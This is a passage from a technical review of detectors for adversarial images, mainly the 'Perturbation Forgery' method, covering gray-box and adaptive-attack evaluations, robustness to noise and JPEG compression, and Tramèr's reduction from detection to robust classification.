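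Noise fitted to CIFAR-10 works well when the detector trains on ImageNet100 photographs, so the forged noise isn't the cause. The detector needs to train on natural images like those it will receive in use. When Wang and colleagues trained one detector on both datasets, its AUROC on ImageNet100 rose to between 0.990 and 0.995, about the same as for a detector trained on ImageNet100 alone. One detector can therefore handle both kinds of image, but this result doesn't show that it would work on a third.

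A more useful test would use two collections of ordinary photographs at the same resolution, which is closer to what happens when a service's users buy new phones. SPAD, which uses the same network, failed to transfer from LFW to CelebA-HQ, but some detectors can make such a transfer. *Discerning the Chaos* (Jain, Roy and colleagues, 2024) trained a detector called CIAI on natural, attacked and noisy faces from CelebA. On two other collections of faces, it caught about 99% or more of FGSM and PGD images and passed more than 99% of natural ones.

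### Tests by other groups

As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication of these gray-box results. Zhou and colleagues ran Perturbation Forgery as a baseline in 2026, but only against an attacker who knew about the detector. Other recent papers use different baselines. Zhang and colleagues tested their unified framework, which uses Mahalanobis distance, on Diff-PGD images from ImageNet, but the only existing methods they discuss are LID and the 2018 Mahalanobis detector. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses six baselines, including EPS-AD but not Perturbation Forgery.

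Jain and colleagues independently found that SPAD was between 99% and 100% accurate on faces from LFW and CelebA-HQ that had been attacked with FGSM, PGD, BIM or RFGSM. This suggests that other groups can get good results by training on artificial noise, but the evidence covers only the attacks that SPAD already handled best. The generator-based results, which are the main reason to prefer Perturbation Forgery to SPAD or EPS-AD, still come from only one group. A replication should be affordable, since the code is public and Wang and colleagues used only two consumer graphics cards.

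### Grainy photographs

A useful detector should let through the grainy pictures a camera takes in dim light. Feinman and Ma included such harmless noise in their tests, but Wang and colleagues report no such test. Their method, Perturbation Forgery, needs this test more than most methods do, because it trains its network to label an image adversarial when it contains random noise on its edges. Such noise would rarely fool a classifier, so the network learns to flag mostly harmless noise, in the hope that real attacks look similar.

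Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than attacks do. Jain and colleagues found that Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of a classifier that labels faces by gender from 99.6% to 97.8%, while FGSM lowered it to 4.9%. A service that rejected every noisy photograph would therefore lose many that its classifier could have labeled correctly. If 2% of images were grainy and the detector flagged half of them, those images alone would cause 10,000 false alarms per million images, as many as a 1% false positive rate produces on a million ordinary images.

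*RAID* compares its attack on detectors of AI-generated images with random noise limited to the same maximum change. The attack reduced the detectors' AUROC by 65% to 87%, while the noise reduced it by only 10% to 16%. A similar check would be useful for Perturbation Forgery. One could add random noise within 4/255 to natural images and measure how well the detector separates them from FGSM images. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the detector can't distinguish the attack from random noise.

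A possible remedy is to train the detector to separate harmless noise from attacks. Jain and colleagues trained one version of their own detector, CIAI, to classify faces as natural, attacked or harmlessly noisy. On CelebA it correctly classified more than 99% of natural, FGSM and PGD faces, and 91% of faces with Gaussian noise. It also recognised 94% of faces with speckle noise, which it had not seen in training.

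This is harder to do with Perturbation Forgery, because it uses random noise in place of an attack. If the training set contained grainy photographs labelled "natural", the network would have to tell camera noise from forged noise by subtler signs, such as how neighbouring pixels vary together. FGSM's covariance matrix may contain such signs, but then the quality of the fit, which hardly seems to matter now, could become very important.

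### Compressed photographs

JPEG compression can cause false alarms too. Kim and colleagues built a detector that crops an image in three ways and records how the outputs of eight deepfake detectors change. In a first test, it separated adversarial faces from unaltered fake ones with an AUROC of 0.98. On the contest's test images, it wrongly flagged 87% of those with an estimated JPEG quality below 50 and 6.7% of those with an estimated quality of 90 or above.

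A test with random noise alone might not have revealed this problem. When Kim and colleagues altered 20 real images in various ways, JPEG compression at quality 70 produced responses more like those to an attack than Gaussian noise did. Their detector works very differently from Perturbation Forgery, so its error rates don't carry over. But JPEG compression often leaves faint ripples beside sharp edges, where Perturbation Forgery also places its training noise, so a heavily compressed photograph could well set off a detector trained this way.

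Compression can also hide an attack by removing some of its noise. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues smoothed each image slightly and measured how much the output of EFFORT, a deepfake detector, changed. For face swaps, the size of this change separated adversarial images from others with an AUROC of 0.89, but JPEG compression at quality 80 lowered the AUROC to 0.68. Many services compress every uploaded picture, so a defender would need to measure both false alarms and missed attacks on compressed images. Wang and colleagues report neither for Perturbation Forgery.

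## What happens when the attacker knows the detector

Between 2017 and 2021, three evaluations tested nearly twenty detectors against attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector at once. The attacks defeated or badly weakened every detector, including some with near-perfect gray-box scores. Perturbation Forgery kept an AUROC of about 0.9 in its designers' white-box test, but that test used a kind of attack that often makes a detector look stronger than it is.

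### What a gray-box score measures

At a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine settings, so the image has up to about $10^{2931}$ altered versions. A gray-box test usually runs the detector on only one of them, the one an attack such as PGD produces. Most of the others wouldn't fool the classifier, but an attacker who knows the detector needs only one that fools both. We can't learn from a gray-box score whether such a version exists or how hard it is to find.

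Wang and colleagues call AutoAttack, BPDA+EOT and the minimum-margin attack adaptive, which is misleading because they ran all three without giving them any information about the detector. The AUROC on ImageNet100 was between 0.993 and 0.994 for these attacks and 0.991 for ordinary PGD, so they were slightly easier to detect than PGD. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, treat it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence.

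### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. Two correspond to the gray-box and white-box attackers. The third, the limited-knowledge attacker, knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has no access to the trained network.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker ignored them. When the attacker took the detector into account, all ten failed. Five gave no extra protection, three slightly increased how much the attacker had to change the image, and two helped only on simple images.

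One of the ten, by Gong and others, closely resembles Perturbation Forgery's detector. It is a separate neural network trained to tell natural images from adversarial ones, but it trains on real adversarial images instead of forged ones. On handwritten digits it was 98% accurate when the attacker ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to fool the detector too, they succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10 the increase was less than 5%.

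Keeping the trained detector secret doesn't help much. A limited-knowledge attacker can train a substitute detector on similar images and craft images that fool it, hoping they also fool the real one. Carlini and Wagner report that this attack also worked. It is a realistic threat to Perturbation Forgery, whose code is public and whose training needs only natural photographs and one run of FGSM. Neither the gray-box nor the white-box tests cover this attack.

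### Detectors among thirteen defences

Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, most of which had already been tested this way, and got past all of them. The designers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

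Five of the thirteen try to detect attacks:

- *The Odds are Odd* adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's outputs shift.
- A generative classifier adds a detection step that rejects images with unusual class probabilities.
- A detector for speech recognition compares the transcript of part of a recording with the matching part of the full transcript.
- *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* uses a separate detector for each class and trains these detectors on attacks.
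- *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* checks how an image responds to noise and how many steps an attack needs to change its label.

*The Odds are Odd* claimed to detect 71% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its detector relies on two properties of standard attacks. PGD pushes an image so far into the wrong class that the classifier becomes unusually confident, while C&W stops just past the boundary, where a little noise changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial images whose class scores matched those of a natural image from another class. The detector caught only 17% of them, and a version that used ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When they also made the images stable under noise, none were detected, and every image still fooled the classifier.

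The detector had learned what PGD and C&W images usually look like, but adversarial images can look different. Perturbation Forgery may have the same weakness, because it starts from the noise that FGSM usually leaves. Its random shifts vary this noise, but they don't include noise that an attacker has chosen because this detector misses it.

Tramèr and colleagues also fooled the speech recogniser and its detector every time. The largest change they had to make to a recording had a median size of 41 levels without the detector and 46 with it, on a scale of 65,536 levels. The detector's designers had tried a similar attack and found that it sometimes failed, even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. That should have made them suspicious, because an attack with no such limit can always succeed eventually.

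### Why adding the two goals together can fail

Many of these tests went wrong because of how they combined the attacker's two goals. The obvious approach is to add them up. Wang and colleagues do this in their white-box test, where the attacker looks for the perturbation $\eta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon}\; L\left(f(x+\eta),y\right)+\alpha\,L\left(f_d(x+\eta),y_d\right)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $f_d$ is the detector, $y$ is the correct label and $y_d$ is the label "adversarial". Each loss $L$ is high when the network is wrong, and $\alpha$ sets the detector's weight relative to the classifier.

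The trouble is that a very high loss on one network can make up for a low loss on the other. Suppose the classifier gives the wrong label when its loss is above 1, the detector passes the image when its loss is above 1, and the attacker can choose from three altered images:

| Image | Classifier's loss | Detector's loss | Sum with $\alpha = 1$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | Wrong label, flagged |
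| B | 2 | 2 | 4.0 | Wrong label, passed |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 4.2 | Correct label, passed |

Only B is a successful attack, but it has the lowest sum. An attack that maximises the sum picks A, and the defender concludes that the detector works. No weight $\alpha$ selects B in this example, because B beats A only if $\alpha$ is above 4.67 and beats C only if $\alpha$ is below 0.9.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses its budget on a goal it has already met. Even when some weight would yield a successful image, the attacker doesn't know it beforehand, and the suitable weight may change during the search. The two gradients may also point in nearly opposite directions, so each step towards one goal undoes progress towards the other.

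The usual loss, cross-entropy, makes this worse because the size of its gradient can vary enormously. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1%, and the detector is 99.999% sure that the image is adversarial. At each network's final output, the classifier's gradient is then 0.99 and the detector's is 0.00001. The attacker has already fooled the classifier and only needs to get past the detector. With equal weights, though, nearly all of the next step may go towards making the classifier more wrong, so a detector can seem robust simply because it is very confident.

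Bryniarski and colleagues pursue one goal at a time instead of adding the two together. Their attack changes the image to fool the classifier until the classifier is wrong, then changes it to fool the detector. Another version also removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal.

### Four detectors at or below chance

Bryniarski and colleagues used these attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The honeypot defence plants weaknesses in the classifier that attacks tend to exploit, which makes the attacks easy to recognise. Dense-layer analysis looks at patterns of activity inside the classifier, and the sensitivity inconsistency detector compares two versions of the classifier. The fourth detector uses steganalysis to look for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

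The table gives the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen wrong label and also passed the detector. For the new attacks, the threshold flagged 5% of natural images. The smaller budget, 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 2.6/255.

| Detector | Earlier tests, 0.01 | New attacks, 0.01 | New attacks, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 100% |
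| Sensitivity inconsistency | At most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% |

Allowing more false alarms wouldn't make these detectors secure. Even with a threshold that flagged half of all natural images, 62% to 98% of attacks at 8/255 succeeded, depending on the detector.

Bryniarski and colleagues report an AUROC below 0.5 for all four, though for steganalysis it was almost exactly 0.5 because the attack had trouble pushing an image's score below that of the original photograph. The steganalysis result is also a little less direct than the others, because the team rebuilt that detector with a small neural network in place of its original final stage and tested only the simpler of its two sets of pixel features. The original designers of the honeypot defence and dense-layer analysis confirmed that the adversarial images for those two worked.

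The honeypot defence shows how little we can learn from a gray-box score about how a detector will perform against an attacker who knows it. Before using their own attack, Bryniarski and colleagues tried plain FGSM on the defence, and the detector's AUROC was 0.994, about as high as Perturbation Forgery's gray-box scores. The steganalysis result also matters for Perturbation Forgery because both methods look for noise in the pixels, which evidently doesn't stop an attacker from fooling both the classifier and the detector.

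### Perturbation Forgery's white-box test

Wang and colleagues ran one test in which the attacker could use the detector. They added the detector's loss to the objectives of five attacks, with $\alpha$ set to 1 and a budget of 4/255, and measured the AUROC on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| BIM | 0.918 |
| PGD | 0.917 |
| DIM | 0.906 |
| MIM | 0.903 |
| AutoAttack | 0.902 |

They describe the average AUROC, 0.909, as evidence of robustness. It is much better than guessing, but for PGD the AUROC had been 0.997 when the attack ignored the detector. If the scores follow two bell curves with equal spread, as assumed before, a detector with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.92 catches only about 31% to 36% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. That estimate is rough and may be too low, but it suggests that even this simple attack gets many images past the detector.

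It isn't clear how many of those images are useful to an attacker. Suppose 650 of 1,000 adversarial images pass the detector. If all of them also fool the classifier, the attack succeeds 65% of the time. If they pass only because the attack weakened the noise so much that the classifier still gets them right, the attack never succeeds. The AUROC would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the classifier's answer. Bryniarski and colleagues use a more informative measure, the share of images that fool the classifier and pass the detector at a fixed false positive rate.

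The test also uses only one weighting, with a weight of 1. Since the detector is an ordinary network that is very confident about most attacks, this weight may have left it with almost no influence on the search, which would make the test closer to a gray-box test than it appears. Reporting results for a wide range of weights would improve the test, and using an attack that doesn't add the two losses would improve it more.

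The search may also have been too short, if Wang and colleagues kept to their usual ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues criticise the tests of another defence for stopping after 20 to 40 steps and never restarting from a different point, because such a search may end before it finds the best image.

It is also unclear how the result would carry over to larger pictures. The ImageNet100 photographs have 64 times as many values as CIFAR-10 pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes to many values add up in a neural network. The detector is itself a neural network, so by their argument the larger size should help the attacker. But a larger picture also gives the detector more places to find noise. Only a white-box test on such pictures would show which effect is stronger.

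When the attacker knew the detector, the share of image pairs that the detector ranked wrongly rose from about 0.3% to 8% for PGD. This rise counts against Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the detector holds up because its open covering includes the noise of white-box attacks. If the covering explained the result, knowing the detector shouldn't help the attacker much, since the noise stays within the same budget and should be covered either way.

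### Training the detector on attacks aimed at it

Experiments on similar detectors suggest that a stronger attack could greatly lower Perturbation Forgery's white-box score. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) trained six ordinary networks to recognise PGD images on each of three datasets, giving 18 detectors. All 18 had an AUROC of 1.00 on new PGD images. The attacks of Bryniarski and colleagues reduced 15 to 0.00 and left only one above 0.5, at about 0.6.

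These detectors trained on real PGD noise instead of forged noise, and the budget was 16/255, four times that in Perturbation Forgery's test. A smaller budget restricts the attacker more, but the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues broke mostly failed at about 2.6/255, so a budget of 4/255 isn't much reassurance.

Lapid and colleagues propose a remedy called RADAR, which applies adversarial training to the detector rather than the classifier. In each round, the defender attacks the classifier and the current detector together, then trains the detector to recognise the resulting images. The classifier keeps its accuracy on natural images because its weights never change, although the detector may still reject some of those images.

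With a threshold that flagged 5% of natural images, the average success rate of adaptive attacks was 84% to 99% before this training, depending on the dataset and the attack, and 2% or less afterwards. The trained detectors' AUROC was at least 0.94 in every adaptive test. The detectors also did well on attacks aimed at classifiers they hadn't trained with.

However, RADAR trained its detectors with one of Bryniarski and colleagues' attacks and tested them with the same attack and a closely related one. The results show that the detectors learned to resist those attacks, but a different attack might still succeed. Bryniarski and colleagues had warned against using their method on new defences without adapting it.

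The retrained detectors generally did better as the attacker's budget grew, which also suggests that the attacks in the test were too weak. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can use any image allowed at 4/255, so a good attack should never succeed less often with the larger budget. An attack that does is missing images that would have worked. The true success rate at 16/255 is therefore at least as high as the highest rate measured at any smaller budget, and perhaps much higher.

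Lapid and colleagues also found that the attacks stopped making progress after a few steps, which they read as a sign of robustness. They may be right, but misleading gradients can also stall an attack. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested had a loss that fluctuated so sharply that its gradients were useless beyond a tiny distance. Its reported accuracy under attack was 50%, but this fell to 0.16% once the attack averaged the gradient over many nearby points. Testing RADAR with the same averaging, or with an attack that uses no gradients, would help show which explanation applies.

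The best-tested example of an adversarially trained detector is *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, by Yin and others. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive because it was simple and had been tested carefully. They then noticed that the attack used in those tests was set up to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, when it only needed to pass the detector for the class the classifier had chosen. An attack with a better objective reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11% for one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% for another, with 5% false positives.

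Those figures are well above zero, and more steps and restarts lowered them by only about one percentage point, so training a detector on attacks can give real protection. But the better version was still less accurate under attack than a classifier trained with ordinary adversarial training, which needs no detector. RADAR's results are much better at twice the budget. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but an improvement that large needs an independent test before a defender relies on it.

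### Measuring how easily the label changes

A2D ("attack as defence") instead tests how robust each image's label is. It attacks every incoming image and flags the image if its label changes too easily. Like PCD, it relies on adversarial images being close to the boundary between two classes. This signal depends on the classifier, so an attacker can't remove it just by making the noise look more natural.

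An attacker can move an adversarial image away from the classifier's decision boundary, as BIM does when it keeps going after the label has changed. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, by Hu and others, tries to prevent this evasion with two checks. The first flags an image if random noise changes the classifier's output too much, which catches images very close to the boundary. The second flags an image if an attack needs too many steps to change its label, which catches images pushed too far into the wrong class.

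The detector's designers tested it with an objective that combined four losses, and it seemed to hold up. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four at once. They also found that the designers' version of PGD left out the sign function, which made it much weaker than the standard attack. Their attack started with a confident adversarial image and moved it back towards the original until it passed both checks. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught nothing on either dataset.

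This shows that the basic assumption is unsafe, because some adversarial images lie at a normal distance from the boundary and respond normally to noise. It doesn't prove that A2D would fail, since A2D measures robustness differently. A defender would need evidence that such images are rare or hard to find for the particular classifier. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that matching the class scores of natural images would be harder on an adversarially trained classifier, so detection and adversarial training might work better together. Running attacks on every image also takes time, which matters for a busy service.

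### Attacks on a whole window

Zhou and colleagues argue that testing images in sets makes adaptive attacks harder. They modified PGD to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the test's statistic. The table gives the share of attacked windows each test flagged on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. In each row, the attack targets that row's statistic.

| Test | 10 queries, ordinary PGD | 10 queries, adaptive | 20 queries, adaptive | 50 queries, adaptive |
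|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 100% | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| PCD | 49% | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| USAD | 100% | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

VD, which measures how spread out the images are, did best against ordinary PGD and worst once the attacker targeted it. PCD's performance dropped much less. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can easily restore a normal spread but has more trouble making each image stable under noise while still fooling the classifier. That is a reason to keep PCD in the combined test, even though it added nothing against ordinary PGD on this classifier.

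USAD's result is impressive, but the test has some of the same problems as Perturbation Forgery's. The attack again optimises for two goals at once, and the results don't show how many of the images still fooled the classifier. It is also a little suspicious that USAD did so much better than either of its parts. Perhaps the attacker can't lower both statistics together, or perhaps the formula that combines them is just harder for this attack to optimise, in which case a better attack could evade USAD more often. Testing an attack that targets whichever statistic is still too high would help show which explanation is right.

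The permutation test's guarantee doesn't help here, because it covers false alarms and not missed attacks.

Zhou and colleagues point out that larger windows restore the test's power, and their results support this for windows full of adversarial images. But an attacker who knows about the window can send fewer adversarial images, and USAD does poorly when a window contains only a few, even if the attack isn't designed to evade the test. So the adaptive results are most relevant to an attacker who must send many adversarial images in a short time.

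### Why ready-made attacks aren't enough

AutoAttack automates attacks on classifiers, but Tramèr and colleagues note that it can't be applied directly to many defences that detect attacks, and they doubt that any tool could replace an attack designed by hand. Their results support this doubt. AutoAttack had been used on four of the thirteen defences they examined, and it only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely.

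Bryniarski and colleagues think that automated tools could adopt their way of handling an attack's two goals. That would at least catch detectors that survive only because the attack combined those goals in a badly weighted sum. A detector that passed might still fail against an attack designed for it, since a defence can always be built to stop one attack without being robust to others.

Detectors are also difficult to compare under adaptive attack. Zhou and colleagues compare USAD with Perturbation Forgery using an adaptive version of the C&W attack. But USAD tests whole windows and Perturbation Forgery tests single images, so their detection rates don't measure the same thing.

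## Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Breaking a detector by hand takes expert work, and a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the detector is robust. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) offers a quicker check. It proves that a robust detector can be turned into a classifier that resists perturbations half as large. This classifier would be far too slow to use, but its implied robustness can be compared with that of existing robust classifiers, which researchers have tested more thoroughly than detectors. If a detector's results imply a classifier more robust than any existing one, the detector is probably less robust than those results suggest.

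Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier labels 90% of images correctly under every attack within 4/255. The second is that a classifier with a detector labels or flags 90% correctly under every attack within 8/255. Most experts would have doubted the first claim, because the best figure at the time was about 79%, and the theorem implies that the second is just as strong.

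### When a detector counts as robust

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system $f$, which returns either a class or the symbol $\bot$, meaning that it flags the image. The robust risk with detection is the share of natural images on which the system fails:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\,f(x)\neq y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\text{ for some }\hat x\text{ within }\epsilon\text{ of }x\,\right]$$

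Here $x$ is a natural image and $y$ is its correct label. The system must label $x$ correctly. Flagging it counts as a failure, because otherwise a detector that flagged everything would be perfect. Every altered version of $x$ within the budget must get either the correct label or a flag.

The words "for some" make this much stricter than a gray-box detection rate, because the image counts as a failure if even one altered version is misclassified and not flagged. The robust risk of a classifier without a detector is defined the same way, except that the classifier can't flag images.

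### Turning a detector into a classifier

Given a system that is robust at $\epsilon$, the new classifier handles an image $\hat x$ as follows:

1. It runs the system on $\hat x$. If the system returns a class, the classifier returns the same class.
2. If the system flags $\hat x$, the classifier searches for any image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that the system accepts, and returns that image's label.
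3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

Suppose an image is a single brightness value, natural cats have the value 100, natural dogs have the value 108, and the attacker's budget is 4. The system labels everything up to 101 as a cat, flags 102, 103 and 104, and labels everything from 105 up as a dog. An attacker can move a cat anywhere from 96 to 104 and a dog anywhere from 104 to 112, but the system either labels the result correctly or flags it, so it is robust at a budget of 4.

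The new classifier should be robust at 2, half the full budget of 4. If an attacker moves a cat from 100 to 102, the system flags it. The classifier then searches from 100 to 104. The system accepts only 100 and 101 in that range, both as cats, so the classifier returns "cat". The guarantee doesn't extend to the full budget because the attacker could then move the cat to 104. The classifier would search from 102 to 106 and find only 105 and 106, which the system accepts as dogs, so it would return "dog".

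The proof works the same way for real images. Take a natural image $x$ on which the system is robust at $\epsilon$, and let the attacker move it to $\hat x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the system accepts $\hat x$, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the system flags $\hat x$, the search can't come back empty, since $x$ is within range and the system accepts it. The search might find some other image $x'$ instead, but a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so

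$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

where $d$ is the distance between two images. The system accepted $x'$, which is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so its label must be correct too. The classifier is therefore right wherever the system is robust, and its robust risk at $\epsilon/2$ is no higher than the system's at $\epsilon$.

Engineers use the same idea to correct errors in messages. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver can tell that something went wrong, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. To correct the message, the receiver picks whichever of the two is closer, which works for one flipped digit but not for two. In Tramèr's construction, natural images correspond to 000 and 111, and the perturbation corresponds to the noise.

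### Turning a classifier into a detector

The theorem also has a converse, which turns a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that works against changes of up to $\epsilon$. The detector flags an image if any other image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. For example, suppose a classifier labels values up to 103 as cats and higher values as dogs. If the real cats are at 100 and the real dogs at 108, the classifier is robust at 2. The detector flags 102 to 105, because each of these values is within 2 of a value with the other label. If an attacker moves a cat by up to 4, the result is either still labeled a cat or flagged.

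Suppose the detector accepts an adversarial image with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of that image, including a point halfway back to the natural image. But the halfway point is also within $\epsilon/2$ of the natural image, so a robust classifier would have labeled it correctly.

Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, which is a little too general, because a halfway point doesn't always exist. If the only possible images were one cat and one dog, 1 unit apart, a classifier could be perfect for changes of up to half a unit, but no detector could be robust to changes of up to 1 unit, since the attacker could replace the cat with the dog. This problem doesn't affect a pixel budget such as 4/255, for which a suitable point always exists.

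The converse has a drawback that the first theorem doesn't, because the new detector flags any natural image too close to a boundary between labels, even if the classifier labels it correctly. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, labelled 93.7% of natural images correctly and 73.7% under attack at 8/255. A detector built from it would cover attacks up to 16/255, but it would flag about 20% of natural images that the classifier labels correctly.

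### Whether a slow classifier would be surprising

The search makes the new classifier too slow to use. For an attack within 4/255, it must check every image within 2/255 of the input. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to five settings in that range, which gives up to about $10^{2147}$ images. A search that follows the gradient would be faster, but it could miss images that the system accepts.

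Tramèr argues that the robust classifier is a surprising result even though it has unlimited computing time, because robustness seems to depend more on data than on computation, and his classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is classifying new images. For one simple artificial task, Schmidt and others proved in 2018 that a robust classifier needs more data than an ordinary one, however much computation it uses.

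Later progress complicates this argument. A CIFAR-10 classifier that Rebuffi and others published in 2021 was trained with 1 million synthetic images and got 64.6% of images right at 8/255. The leader in 2026 uses a different network and 300 million synthetic images, and gets 73.7%. RobustBench lists neither as using extra data, so the improvement seems to have come mostly from computation during training. Tramèr's classifier, however, would use its extra time only after training, to search around each image, and nobody seems to have made a classifier much more robust that way.

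Many detectors are also simple statistical tests on a network's features. It would be odd if they solved a problem that years of work on classifiers have not, especially since Carlini and Wagner found no known property that separates adversarial images from natural ones.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors. Few of their designers had reported the robust risk, so he often had to estimate it from other figures:

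$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \le \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + R$$

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of adversarial images that the detector misses, and $R$ is the classifier's error rate on natural images. The sum may count some images twice, so the true risk could be lower. Tramèr left out detectors for which only an AUROC was reported, because an AUROC doesn't give these rates.

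This table compares the robust accuracy implied by six of the detectors with that of the best classifiers he had for comparison, both at half the detector's budget. Budgets not written as fractions limit the Euclidean size of the perturbation.

| Detector | Images | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Handwritten digits | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
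| *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | ImageNet | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. The exceptions were *The Odds are Odd* and an ImageNet detector by Jha and others. Tramèr describes the implied robustness as far beyond the state of the art. This is true of most of the twelve, but *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* implied an improvement of only two percentage points.

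The check can only identify claims that would be surprising if true, so passing it doesn't mean a detector is secure. *The Odds are Odd* passed, yet an adaptive attack reduced its detection rate to zero.

Raghuram and others reported that their detector missed at most 5% of attacks on handwritten digits at a 20% false positive rate, even when the attacks were adaptive. The attacks had a Euclidean budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could usually replace a 3 with a real 8, and a detector would have no basis for flagging a natural image of an 8. The result can't be taken at face value, because the attack in the test must have been much weaker than the budget allowed.

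Most of the other detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Tramèr treated those results as estimates of worst-case performance, which may be a stronger claim than some of the designers intended. The check shows that the same rates are unlikely to hold against every attack within the budget, but it doesn't show that the original measurements were wrong.

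### Detectors with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof, for each image it covers, that no perturbation within the budget can succeed. Weak attacks therefore can't inflate its robust accuracy, so certified defences provide a more reliable test of whether detection is about twice as easy as classification.

A certified classifier by Zhang and others reached 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The converse implies that a slow detector can reach 39% at 8/255. A fast certified detector by Sheikholeslami and others reached 37% at that budget. When Tramèr doubled both budgets, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%.

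The agreement is striking, but it comes from only two comparisons. Tramèr also warns that the theorem is less informative about certified defences, where more computation can clearly help. Given unlimited time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget. The agreement may partly reflect how well the proof techniques of the time worked for both tasks.

### What Perturbation Forgery's scores would imply

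In gray-box tests on CIFAR-10, Perturbation Forgery caught about 98% of attacks within 4/255 at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose it could do this against every perturbation within that budget, and that the classifier it protects mislabels 4% of natural images. The robust risk would be at most 1% + 2% + 4% = 7%. By Tramèr's theorem, there would then be a slow classifier with at least 93% robust accuracy at 2/255. (An ordinary Wide ResNet-28-10 on RobustBench mislabels 5.2% of natural images, which would make it 92%.)

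In 2022 this would have been a remarkable claim, because the best classifier Tramèr had for comparison reached 85% at 2/255. It's harder to judge now because RobustBench ranks these classifiers at 8/255. The current leader scores 73.7% at 8/255 and 93.7% on natural images. Its score at 2/255 must lie between the two, since a smaller budget can't help the attacker and robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on natural images.

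Rebuffi's classifier gets about 88.5% of natural images right, and its accuracy falls by only about 3.5 points at perturbations of 2/255, compared with 24 points at 8/255. If the leader's accuracy falls in the same proportion, it would be roughly 91% at 2/255. A figure of 93% would then be only slightly above the best available.

Such a result would still be surprising for this method, because Perturbation Forgery only adds a small detector to a classifier with almost no robustness, whereas today's leader needed an enormous training set. But Wang and colleagues didn't measure the worst case. The 98% comes from attacks designed without regard to the detector, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

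The white-box scores are closer to what the theorem requires, and they imply a much less robust classifier. If the detector catches 31% to 36% of white-box attacks at a 1% false positive rate, as the bell-curve estimate suggests, the same calculation gives a classifier with at least 26% to 31% robust accuracy at 2/255. Classifiers had passed that level long before, so the white-box result is plausible, though a stronger attack could still lower it.

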